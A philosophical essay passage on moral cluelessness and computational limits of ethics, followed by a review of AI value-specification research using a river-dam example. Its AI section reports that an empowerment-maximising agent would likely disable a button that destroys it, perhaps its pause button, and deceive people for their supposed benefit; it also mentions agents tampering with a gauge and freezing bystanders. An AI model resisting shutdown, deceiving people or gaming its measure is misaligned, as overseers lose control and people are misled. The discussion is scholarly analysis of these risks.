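Lenman also argues that even if the unseen effects cancel in expectation, we are left with very weak reasons. He imagines someone choosing between invasion plans for D-Day who has no idea which would kill more soldiers, but knows that a dog will break its leg if one of them is carried out. The dog's injury gives him only a feeble reason to choose the other plan. The MIT notes reply that a human life doesn't become less valuable because other lives are also at stake. That seems right. The dog's leg is a weak reason because a broken leg matters less than a death, and it would be just as weak if no soldiers' lives were at stake.

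Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, argues on statistical grounds that Lenman is too pessimistic, because certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences. The dam's figures show how this could work. One dam has a 54 per cent chance of doing more good than harm. But if authorities make 1,000 such decisions and the unseen effects are all independent, the known benefits add up to 10,000 points, while the unseen effects typically add up to only about 2,500 points above or below zero. The policy then has a better than 99.9 per cent chance of doing more good than harm. A consequentialist can therefore recommend simple rules without being able to trace the effects of any single act.

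This calculation assumes that the unseen effects have no overall tendency toward good or harm. If dams tend to destabilise the regions around them, the harm will grow with the number of dams as steadily as the benefit does.

Switching to expected consequences also has a drawback. A utilitarian who uses them only as a decision procedure still has to answer Lenman's point about Hitler. If she makes them her criterion of rightness, she can say that Hitler acted wrongly because he had every reason to expect terrible consequences. But rightness then depends on the agent's evidence, so she can no longer say that ignorance affects only the use of her theory.

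### Complex cluelessness

Greaves calls the cases discussed so far "simple". In complex cases, we have some reasons to expect that one act will have much better long-run effects, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. One of her examples is a charity that gives out bednets to protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives probably affects the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't cancel them as we did the stories about the tyrant.

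Suppose the river runs through two hostile countries. A shared electricity supply might bring them closer together, or the upstream country might use the dam to threaten its neighbour. Lasting peace would be worth 1,000 points. The planners have consulted historians and can say only that building would change the probability of peace by some amount between −0.02 and +0.02. If p is the change, the expected value of building is

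10 + 1,000 × p.

The score for building ranges from 10 − 20 = −10 to 10 + 20 = 30, while not building scores 0. Building is better if p is above −0.01 and worse if p is below it. The historians' evidence doesn't show which is true, so the theory doesn't determine whether to build.

This isn't a tie, because a small bonus for one option would break a tie. If the dam also produced 5 points' worth of electricity, its expected value would run from −5 to +35, and the planners still would not know whether to build it. They would need a known benefit of more than 20.

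Greaves considers three rules for choosing when the evidence supports a range of probabilities. On a liberal rule, an act is permissible unless some alternative is better on every probability in the range, so the planners may build or not. On a restrictive rule, an act is permissible only if no alternative is better on any probability in the range, so both choices are wrong. On the third rule, there is no definite fact about whether building is permissible. Greaves thinks the third best explains why such decisions feel uncomfortable, because people who know two options are equally good are happy to pick one at random.

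She also takes seriously the view that a rational agent must simply settle on a probability. But one planner might settle on p = 0 and build, while an equally careful colleague settles on −0.015 and refuses. If expected value is the criterion, each acts rightly given her own estimate.

Greaves points out that choosing a job or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people manage these decisions without much distress. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than she thinks. The distinction does look hard to draw. For example, kindness to strangers may spread, so even helping an old lady across the road might have systematic effects that we can't estimate.

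### Outcomes nobody has thought of

The planners can at least study the chance of peace, but they can't study an outcome that hasn't occurred to them, as the graves hadn't at first. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter most in at least some important decisions. In a 2021 talk on longtermism, Joe Roussos argued that we are probably unaware of the most important long-run effects of our actions. Longtermists often reply that we can avoid cluelessness by aiming at outcomes that will last, such as the survival of humanity. Roussos and Karim Jebari have argued that this conclusion is premature for efforts to prevent human extinction. Even if an outcome may last for ages, we also need to know which present acts make it more likely.

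Anthony DiGiovanni has developed the problem furthest. His *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025) argues that people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant, can't tell which of their options is better. He distinguishes two gaps in their knowledge. Some outcomes have never occurred to them, and he puts these into a "catch-all". They can describe other outcomes only coarsely. For example, "peace between the two countries" covers both a friendly union and a pact between two dictators to crush their opponents, so the planners' figure of 1,000 is a guess at an average over cases they haven't listed.

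He proposes that we calculate each option's expected value under every reasonable way of filling in the missing details. One option is better than another only if its expected value is higher in every case. He thinks this almost never happens when we count all consequences for all time.

DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume the contents of the catch-all cancel out, as the stories about the tyrant did, because each discovery should change what we expect of the rest. Engineers who built reservoirs in the 1950s didn't know that newly flooded soil can cause mercury to build up in fish. Suppose that eight of the ten side effects discovered since then count against dams. The planners might expect most of the undiscovered ones to count against dams too. But if researchers mainly looked for harms, they may have missed benefits. The planners can't correct for this because they don't know how people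 come to think of new possibilities.

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill think unawareness threatens expected value no more than ordinary uncertainty does, because in both cases we lack information but can still weigh the possibilities. DiGiovanni, in a 2026 summary of his argument, replies that an uncertain person can at least specify the outcomes she is weighing. He has a point, but people do sometimes estimate a total without listing its parts. An insurer, for example, may set money aside for unforeseen claims based on the size of past ones. This works because insurers eventually learn what the claims cost, but nobody will ever have a record of the total effects of dams over all time.

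Others object that the argument would make us clueless about everything, since we are never aware of every possibility. DiGiovanni accepts that everyday choices raise the same difficulty, but thinks it is too small to change the answer in those cases. If the planners only wanted to protect the town for 50 years, they could probably compare the dam with embankments well enough.

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for replies to DiGiovanni, which drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that we can sometimes rule options out even when we can't find the best one. Suppose the authority could also build a half-height dam, whose expected value runs from −8 to +10 as p rises from −0.02 to +0.02.

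| | p = −0.02 | p = +0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Full dam | −10 | +30 |
| Half-height dam | −8 | +10 |
| No dam | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin between full dam and no dam | −5 | +15 |

The coin toss beats the half-height dam throughout the range, so the planners have a reason to reject it. They still can't choose between the full dam and no dam. Thornley suggests choosing an option that is uniquely best on at least one reasonable set of probabilities. In *Results*, one of the judges calls this very thin support, because the same option may look terrible on another set.

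Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed that preferences should come in degrees. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The full dam has a midpoint of 10 and a half-width of 20, and not building has 0 for both, so the preference for building is 10/20 = 0.5. This is more informative than "no verdict". But if the historians had put the lower limit of p at −0.04, the dam's range would be −30 to +30 and the preference would be 0. One judge objected that the limits of such ranges are hopelessly vague.

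Another essay recommended basing decisions on the interests of people whose interests we can assess. The dam would clearly protect the townspeople and harm the fishers, so the planners would weigh those effects and set aside the distant descendants about whom they are clueless. Many planners probably do something like this already. But building may be clearly better for some distant people and clearly worse for others, and the planners would then have to count them too.

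The judges said the essays hadn't significantly changed their minds, and they withheld a further prize of up to $50,000. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so their verdict is only modest evidence that his argument stands.

### The cost of working out the answer

Even a planner who knew every outcome and its exact value might be unable to find the best plan. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, studies this limit with the mathematics computer scientists use to measure how hard problems are. He begins with a diner choosing from 30 salad ingredients. Rating each ingredient separately takes only 30 steps, but the diner may choose ingredients that go badly together, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple. Finding the best combination means comparing 2³⁰ − 1 = 1,073,741,823 possible salads, which would take about 34 years at one a second.

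An authority with 30 optional measures, such as embankments, fish channels and new housing, can combine them into about a billion different packages. The measures interact. For example, embankments might cut a fish channel off from the spawning grounds. A computer that scored a billion packages a second would need about a second for 30 measures, more than 36 years for 60, and about 38 million years for 80.

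Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Nobody has found such a method for problems like the salad bar, and most experts believe none exists. Stenseke found that most of the problems he took from consequentialism, theories of duty and virtue ethics were intractable too, especially when an agent had to meet the theory's ideal perfectly. Some are undecidable, meaning no procedure can solve every instance.

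These results mostly concern the worst case, and real problems are often easier. If the 30 measures fall into ten groups of three and interact only within their groups, the authority has to check only 80 combinations (10 × 2³). It could also accept a good package instead of the best one.

Computational limits undermine moral theories less than cluelessness does. When the planners have too many packages to compare, there is still a best one, just as there is a shortest route through the 50 towns. A utilitarian can fairly say that this limits the use of her theory without undermining the theory itself. She can't say the same about the two hostile countries if her criterion is expected value, because the evidence in that case doesn't determine which option is better.

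### How different kinds of theory fare

| | Unclear long-run effects | Outcomes nobody has thought of | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | No verdict when either option could be better | No score for what is missing | Plans multiply exponentially |
| Constraints | Little effect on flat bans, more on duties to help | People can break a ban unknowingly | Easy to check one act, harder to plan around many rules |
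| Virtue | Little effect on motives, more on practical wisdom | Kindness reaches only the people one thinks of | Quick to use, slow to learn |

A constraint is a rule, such as "do not kill the innocent", that people must follow even when breaking it would have better results. DiGiovanni thinks constraints against dishonesty and virtues such as compassion can still guide people who are clueless about total consequences. This answers critics who say that cluelessness makes no practical difference because we might as well do whatever we were going to do anyway. For example, a planner who was about to flood the graves for a doubtful gain in welfare would no longer have that reason to override the family.

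But constraints are safe only if they are narrow. If a constraint forbids causing anyone's death, people break it whenever they drive to work, because changes in traffic eventually lead to deaths that wouldn't otherwise have happened. William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen call this the paralysis argument. Defenders of constraints can limit them to harms people intend or could foresee. The limited rule is easier to obey but protects less. For example, "Do not knowingly flood graves" allows the planners to flood a burial ground they have mistaken for scrub.

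Most believers in constraints also accept a duty to help others, so consequences matter in their theories too. *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition* quotes one of the judges as saying that any plausible view requires us to save two drowning children rather than one, other things being equal. Anyone who accepts this has to explain why the children's unknown descendants don't cast doubt on it, unless their theory gives no weight to consequences, and few people would accept such a theory.

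Ignorance seems to affect virtue ethics least. A planner can be honest and compassionate whatever happens in 300 years. But a compassionate person wants her help to succeed, so she needs to know what it will do, and compassion alone won't make her think of fishers she has never heard of. Virtue ethics also gives fewer definite verdicts, so there are fewer for ignorance to put in doubt.

### What would settle the dispute

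Evidence could settle part of this question. If historians compared many rivers and found that dams never lower the chance of peace by as much as 0.01, the planners could reach a verdict. Researchers could also compare old long-range forecasts with what happened, to see whether informed people predict effects 50 or 100 years ahead better than chance. If they do, that would support Burch-Brown's confidence in patterns of action. It wouldn't resolve DiGiovanni's concern, which is about a much longer future and effects that nobody is measuring.

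Part of the dispute is about whether a rational person must always have a single probability for each outcome. If so, every option has an expected value and the theory always yields a verdict, although different people may reach different ones. If evidence can be too poor to justify a single probability, the theory will sometimes yield no verdict, however carefully people apply it.

Whether ignorance undermines a moral theory or only its use depends on what the theory is for. Williamson (2022), in *On Cluelessness*, argues that we shouldn't reject theories for failing to guide action, and thinks that cluelessness arguments work better as arguments about knowledge. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument with scepticism about the external world. We may be unable to refute the sceptic, but few of us conclude that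 there is no mind-independent world, and he thinks cluelessness likewise shouldn't make us give up consequentialism. The comparison is fair if a moral theory only describes what makes acts right. It is less convincing if a theory is also meant to help people choose, because we don't expect the claim that an external world exists to guide our choices.

Ignorance could also weaken the evidence for a theory. We test theories partly by comparing their verdicts with our convictions about cases, and we can't do that for utilitarianism if we never know its verdicts. Utilitarians can reply that philosophers use invented cases and stipulate all the consequences. When we ask whether to turn a trolley towards one person to save five, we assume that the choice has no other effects.

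This reply preserves the evidence, so ignorance of consequences doesn't give us much reason to think utilitarianism false. But a theory that passes its tests only when every consequence is stipulated may still leave the planners without an answer, which is a defect under Holly Smith's Useability Demand. They could use the theory with more confidence if they had a reason to leave most of the far future out of their table. Whether they may do so is partly a moral question, and a utilitarian who counts everyone's welfare equally can't easily justify the omission.

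## Specifying values for artificial agents with incomplete models

A planner who leaves something out of her table can add it when a colleague objects. Suppose the river authority builds its dam and lets a computer program decide, hour by hour, how much water to send through the turbines. This artificial agent uses a model of the world to predict the results of its possible actions, then picks the action that scores best on the goal its designers gave it. It may become much better than any planner at raising its score, but whatever the designers left out of the goal has no effect on its choices.

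The philosophical positions suggest different designs for artificial agents. Someone who is confident of a moral theory can write its content into the program. Someone who is unsure can store several theories, or have the program learn what people value. Someone who distrusts content-rich theories can choose a goal that favours no particular outcome. Someone who trusts fair procedures can let the people affected decide. Researchers have tried versions of most of these designs, usually in very simple artificial worlds.

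### Goals that depend on a discarded model

Designers have to state an agent's goal in terms of things in its model of the world, and those things may be missing from a better model the agent adopts later. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature and whose model comes from classical physics. Its designers define temperature by the movement of atoms. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in quantum physics, so once the agent switches to a quantum model, it can't tell from its old definition which states are good.

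Physicists have since defined temperature in quantum terms, and the old thermometers still work, so this crisis has a solution. It is much less clear how an agent could translate a goal such as welfare, because we have no instrument that measures it.

De Blanc proposed translating the goal automatically. A translation matches each state of the new model with one or more states of the old one, giving each match a probability, and the new state's score is the average of its matches' scores, weighted by those probabilities. A program searches for the translation that lets each model most closely reproduce the other's predictions about the results of actions and the agent's sensor readings.

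He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best translation from ten searches was roughly this:

| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
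| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with equal probability | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. If its goal had been to stand on the old square 2, the new square 2 would score 1 and the middle square about 0.5. These scores seem reasonable, but it is hard to say what would make them correct.

For the dam, suppose that the program's old model contains only scrub, and flooding a field of it costs 1 point. A better model divides the scrub into empty land and a burial ground. De Blanc wanted the translation to depend only on the structure of the two models and not on what anyone calls their states. Rising water covers both kinds of land in the same way, and the nearest old state to each is "scrub flooded":

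- Empty land flooded → scrub flooded → −1
- Burial ground flooded → scrub flooded → −1

The program's model now includes the locations of the graves, but the program still floods them for the sake of some bushes. A translation can preserve the designers' old goal but can't add a value they had never considered.

Cohen might say the designers should have started from a more ultimate principle, such as "respect what people hold sacred", which would cover the graves. But the program would also need a definition of "sacred" in terms of its model, and a later model could make that definition useless too.

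The designers could instead define the goal by the agent's observations, such as the reading on a river gauge, because those don't change when the model does. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory. People care about the river itself, and an agent rewarded for the reading may tamper with the gauge. His own method, which he described as ad hoc, covers only models with a finite number of states and needs too much computation for large ones. He also pointed out that people have to reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes, and suggested studying how they do it. The planners had to do this when they discovered the graves. They learned why the graves mattered by listening to the family, and couldn't have learned it by comparing the two models.

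### An objective that leaves out the fishery

A goal can also go wrong when the model never changes. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied an agent whose score covers only some of the things people value. In their mathematical model, people always prefer more of each valued thing, but limited resources force trade-offs. The agent keeps changing the world until its score cannot rise any further.

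They first proved that if the agent settles on a final state, everything missing from its score ends up at its lowest possible level. The proof is that if there were still fish in the river, the agent could raise its score by sending a little of their water through the turbines, so it would not have reached its final state.

Suppose the river has 100 units of water. If t units go through the turbines and f units are left for the fish, the electricity is worth 10√t points and the fishery 20√f. The program's score counts only the electricity.

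| Water through the turbines | Electricity | Fishery | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 20 | 45 | 179 | 224 |
| 64 | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The program helps at first, so an early trial would probably encourage the authority. But it then goes past the best point and ends with half the value it started with. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in an example about recommending online content, where the designer values advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of these the score included, total value eventually fell below its starting level.

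Their main theorem says when the total will fall as low as any level we care to name, whatever the designers put in the score. There are two conditions:

- If the world changes far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than that level.
- At least one omitted thing can get bad enough.

They also give assumptions that guarantee the first condition. Each valued thing must contribute separately to total value and to resource use, and producing more of it must always use at least some minimum amount of resources. The value people gain from spending another unit of resources on it must also shrink towards zero as they get more of it.

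The fishery fits the first condition fairly well, since each extra unit of electricity is worth less than the one before and takes water from the fish. The second is doubtful. The number of fish can't fall below zero, and in the table losing them all lowers the score by at most 200 points. If the river below the dam dried up and people had nothing to drink, the loss would be far greater. So the theorem predicts complete disaster only when the designers omit something whose worst case is extremely bad, and drinking water is a better example than fishing.

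It also relies on everything valuable competing for the same resources. If a new kind of turbine didn't harm fish, the program would not need to take their water. And if the turbines could handle only 20 units, the program would stop at the best point by luck.

A utilitarian can accept the theorem and keep her theory, because the theorem concerns an incomplete list of what people value, and she can say that welfare covers everything on the full list. But she still has to tell a program how to measure welfare, and if Laskowski is right that our moral theories always miss something, every list she writes will be incomplete.

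### Limits and regular reviews

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to forbid the agent to change anything its score omits, so that any rise in the score is a real gain. But in the example, the fish start with all 100 units of water, so the program could never generate electricity. It is also hard to stop an agent from affecting many things that nobody has listed.

The other remedy is to let people revise the score at regular intervals, as defenders of provisional principles would want. Even this fails against the worst possible agent, which might drain the river for a trace of electricity before the first review. The only safe choice then is to switch it off at once. The remedy works if the agent is efficient, meaning that it reduces things the score omits only as much as it needs to for its score. The designers should then include in the score whatever would currently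 benefit people most per unit of resources, and review the score often.

For our dam, that means rewarding electricity until the turbines take 20 units, because up to that point another unit of water is worth more in the turbines than in the river. The authority can stop the program in time if it moves 5 units between reviews, but if it moves 80, the total will already have fallen to 179, below where it began. So the faster an agent can change the world, the more often people have to check on it. They also have to be able to correct it, so the agent must not interfere with the reviews.

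Combining the two remedies does even better in theory. If the score covers the things with the highest and lowest value per unit at each review, and the agent leaves everything else alone, total value approaches the best possible. But all these results assume that the reviewers know what they value and just can't write it all down at once. The authority can correct a program that neglects the fishery because it knows that fish matter. Frequent reviews wouldn't save the graves until a reviewer recognised that losing them mattered.

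### Several theories, or values learned from orders

Designers who are unsure which moral theory is correct could give an agent more than one. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (Rautenbach and Keet, 2020) presents a standard format for storing moral theories as data, so that the same agent can use any of them. In one example, a railway's control system can divert a runaway train from five people towards one worker. It diverts the train if it is set to utilitarianism, or to egoism on the company's behalf, because five deaths would bring worse publicity. It does nothing if it is set to Kant's ethics or divine command theory. Because the theories disagree, someone has to choose between them before the train arrives. Designers could instead weight the theories and have the agent maximise expected choiceworthiness, but any theory that had not been stored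 would still get no weight.

Another approach is to have the agent infer people's values from their behavior. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives orders from a person who knows what she wants but sometimes makes mistakes. The robot assumes that she values certain features of each outcome, such as cost or speed, and estimates from her orders how much weight she gives each one. It then does whatever is best according to that estimate, even if she has just ordered something else.

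If the robot's list of features is correct, an ideal robot of this kind does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if the person makes mistakes. It can recognise a mistaken order because that order doesn't fit her others. But if features are missing from the list, the robot obeys less often than it should, and it can do worse than one that always obeys.

Suppose that each night the dam's program can release none of the spare water, half of it or all of it, and that these options score 2, 1 and 0 for electricity. The operator orders it to release half, because fish eggs need some flow but a full release would wash them away. The program's list of things she might care about contains only electricity. If she values electricity, releasing nothing is best, and if she dislikes it, releasing everything is best. Half is never the single best choice, so the program treats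 her order as a mistake and keeps the water. More orders of this kind won't correct the error, because no weight on electricity can represent a concern for fish.

Milli and colleagues found that extra features do much less harm. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten relevant features, a robot with extra features was more obedient than it needed to be, but it still outperformed a blindly obedient one and eventually learned to ignore the extra features. They recommend giving robots too many features rather than too few. The authority could therefore add fish, silt and anything else its engineers can name, but not something nobody has conceived of.

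They also devised a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to obey. With the right features it nearly always should have, so if the answer is often no, the robot's list of features is probably wrong and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

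This is better than assuming that the list is complete, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's planner had nothing like it for theories she hadn't thought of. But the robot can discover a missing value only if its operator already acts on that value. If he has never heard of the graves, or knows about the fishers and doesn't care, his orders will fit the list perfectly. In the second case, a robot that falls back on obedience will help him ruin the fishers.

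### Empowerment as a goal

Later researchers have tried to avoid learning people's goals. They build on empowerment, a measure Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the most information, in bits, that a person's actions could carry about the later state of the world. If she has k actions and each reliably leads to a different result, her empowerment is log₂ k. An operator with four levers that reliably produce four different flows has 2 bits of empowerment. If the program overrides her so that every lever produces the same flow, her empowerment falls to zero.

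An agent that tries to increase a person's empowerment is following a more exact version of von Foerster's rule about the number of choices. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, object that Klyubin's measure leaves out goals and ignores people's mistakes. They measure power instead by how reliably someone can reach each of a wide range of possible goals. If V(g) is the probability that she would reach goal g if she wanted to, her power in bits is

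W = log₂ Σ V(g)².

Squaring the probabilities rewards reliability. Someone who can choose between two certain results has log₂ 2 = 1 bit, while someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, has log₂ (4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

One experiment tested the idea on a small grid. A person stood behind a locked door, and the robot didn't know which square she wanted to reach. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of her way. This shows that an agent can be useful without knowing anyone's goal, at least when nearly every goal requires the same help. With only one person and one door, the grid was much simpler than a river valley.

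The robot chooses actions with higher scores more often, but not always. Heitzig and Potham chose this design partly because their measure may miss important aspects of power, and they cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result as a reason for caution. The protection is limited, though. For example, under a similar rule in their later paper, with the strength of preference set at 5, the robot is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely to choose an action that scores one bit higher than another.

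The measure shares a weakness with von Foerster's rule, because the number of bits depends on how designers divide up the possible goals. The dam would raise the villagers' power if fishing counted as one goal, and lower it if each combination of pool and net counted separately.

Heitzig and Potham (2026) acknowledge this problem in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They warn that a poor choice of goals, or of how finely the model divides the world, could lead to wishful thinking. They also expect difficulties in deciding who counts as human, as in theories of welfare. The family's wish to visit the graves would be one possible goal among many, and the dead would have no weight because they can't act.

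### How much protection each person gets

In their later paper, Heitzig and Potham derive most of their formula from explicit assumptions. One is that it makes no difference who has how much power. Another is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement, provided the weaker one doesn't overtake. Adding a person with unlimited power changes nothing. For a group of people, these and other assumptions lead to

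P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξW),

where the sum is over everyone and ξ sets how strongly the agent protects the weakest.

With ξ = 1, if two people have 1 bit each, the agent will never take away one person's last choice to benefit the other. But with three people at 1 bit each, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. Reducing one of them to 0 bits and raising the other two to 3 lowers the sum to 1 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 1.25. A smaller sum means a higher P, so the agent would do it. ξ has to be about 10 to protect one fisher's last choice against any gain for 1,000 townspeople who also start with 1 bit each.

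Heitzig and Potham openly describe ξ and similar settings as normative. The agent does not rank goals as better or worse, but its designers must decide how much some people may lose so that others can gain. A consequentialist and a defender of rights would choose very different values of ξ.

From their analysis of simple cases, Heitzig and Potham also predict behaviour that many people would object to. The agent would usually let people pause it, but it would often disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. If it judged itself helpful enough, it might disable the pause button too. It might also give people false beliefs about one another when that would help them reach their goals. For example, it could tell each fisher that all the others were respecting a catch limit, so that she would respect it too. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that such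 effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power by the agent's measure. They suggest that a penalty for misleading people could be added. That would help, but the reason for adding it is a further moral principle, that people ought not to be deceived.

### People the agent isn't helping

Many agents will work for one person in a place that others share. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested how this affects the others. They generated 400 random layouts of walls and boxes on a 25-square grid. Each contained an assistant and two simulated people, a user and a bystander, who kept walking towards changing goals. One kind of assistant tried to increase the user's empowerment over the next three steps. Another tried to infer the user's goal and help her reach it. Neither considered the bystander.

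Yang and colleagues counted a layout as disempowering if the bystander had less influence over what happened next than with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of disempowering layouts, out of 100 for each row.

| What the assistant could do | Increasing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
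| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The choice of goal made a large difference for the two stronger assistants but no reliable difference for the two weaker ones. An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly if it was trying to infer the user's goal. Yang and colleagues think this is because it treated the bystander's movements as noise. An assistant that was increasing the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to stop him.

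The assistant caused some of the harm by doing nothing. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box. The user's goal never appeared there, so the assistant had no reason to move the box and left the bystander trapped. In another, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stayed on that goal for the rest of the run.

These percentages depend on the comparison with a random assistant, which might free a trapped bystander by accident. They could be different if the comparison were with an assistant that stood still. The bystander also never learns to avoid the assistant or complain to its owner, whereas a real one would. But the experiment does show that a goal that is neutral about what its user should want can still lead an assistant to help her at everyone else's expense.

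Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that gave equal weight to the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Of 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased his empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached her own goals less often. Yang and colleagues point out that there is no established answer about whose interests should have priority, and that an assistant may not know enough about each bystander to include them all. If the authority's program works for the town, its designers have to decide whether the fishers are users, bystanders or neither. The program will not account for a fisher they have never heard of, just as the original assistant did not account for the man in the corner.

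### Letting people supply the judgments

Designers could leave these decisions to the people the agent will affect. A quick way is to collect moral judgments and train a program to imitate them. Researchers did this in 2021 with Delphi, a language model that gave moral verdicts on short descriptions of acts. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) criticised the project. Much of Delphi's material came from Reddit. It drew on earlier collections of judgments, and in those that recorded who had supplied them, most contributors were white and lived in the United States. Delphi's developers had three online workers assess each judgment and went with the majority.

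A majority vote of three people can easily leave out a minority's view. If one person in ten in the valley is a fisher and designers pick three people at random, fishers will be in the majority only 2.8 per cent of the time. A more careful sample would help, but Talat and colleagues have a deeper objection. They think people work out their ethics through continuing debate, including dissent from accepted norms, and that an average of today's opinions can't replace that debate. A program trained on the opinions of eighteenth-century Britain would have rated the slave trade acceptable and would have had no way of contributing to the campaign against it.

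The Delphi researchers said they were only describing people's moral views. Talat and colleagues reply that a program that tells someone "you shouldn't" is prescribing, whatever its makers intend. They add that the program can't be held responsible if its advice is wrong. The river authority therefore couldn't excuse the loss of the fishery by saying that its program had learned from the public.

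A fair procedure of the kind Habermas described would preserve the debate. Suppose that the authority holds hearings along the river, and the townspeople and fishers agree that the program must leave 60 units of water in the river while the fish are spawning. This gives the program a definite limit without its designers or the program having to decide how much a fishery is worth. Either side can ask for another hearing if the limit turns out badly. This seems a better way to set ξ, or the weight of a bystander, than leaving the choice to an engineer. But the procedure is slow, and the program's pace matters here as it did for reviews. If the program can transform the river in a week and a hearing takes six months to arrange, the fishery may be gone before the fishers can discuss it.

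Ambiguous wording is a further difficulty for any program that judges cases from descriptions. Talat and colleagues give the example of "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", which could mean that the victim was holding the cheeseburger or that it was the weapon. "Should I do my homework?" could be a question about the rules, the speaker's goals or what she feels like doing, and only the question about rules might be a moral one. Talat and colleagues also cite a 2016 study in which people made different choices when they faced a moral dilemma in virtual reality than when they read about it.

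Language models are far more capable now than in 2021 and probably handle the cheeseburger example well. A better grasp of language doesn't solve the problem of incomplete descriptions, which also affected Kant's test. The authority could ask about each plan in several ways and treat conflicting answers as a warning. But if all its descriptions come from a map that shows only scrub, the program will approve flooding the valley every time.
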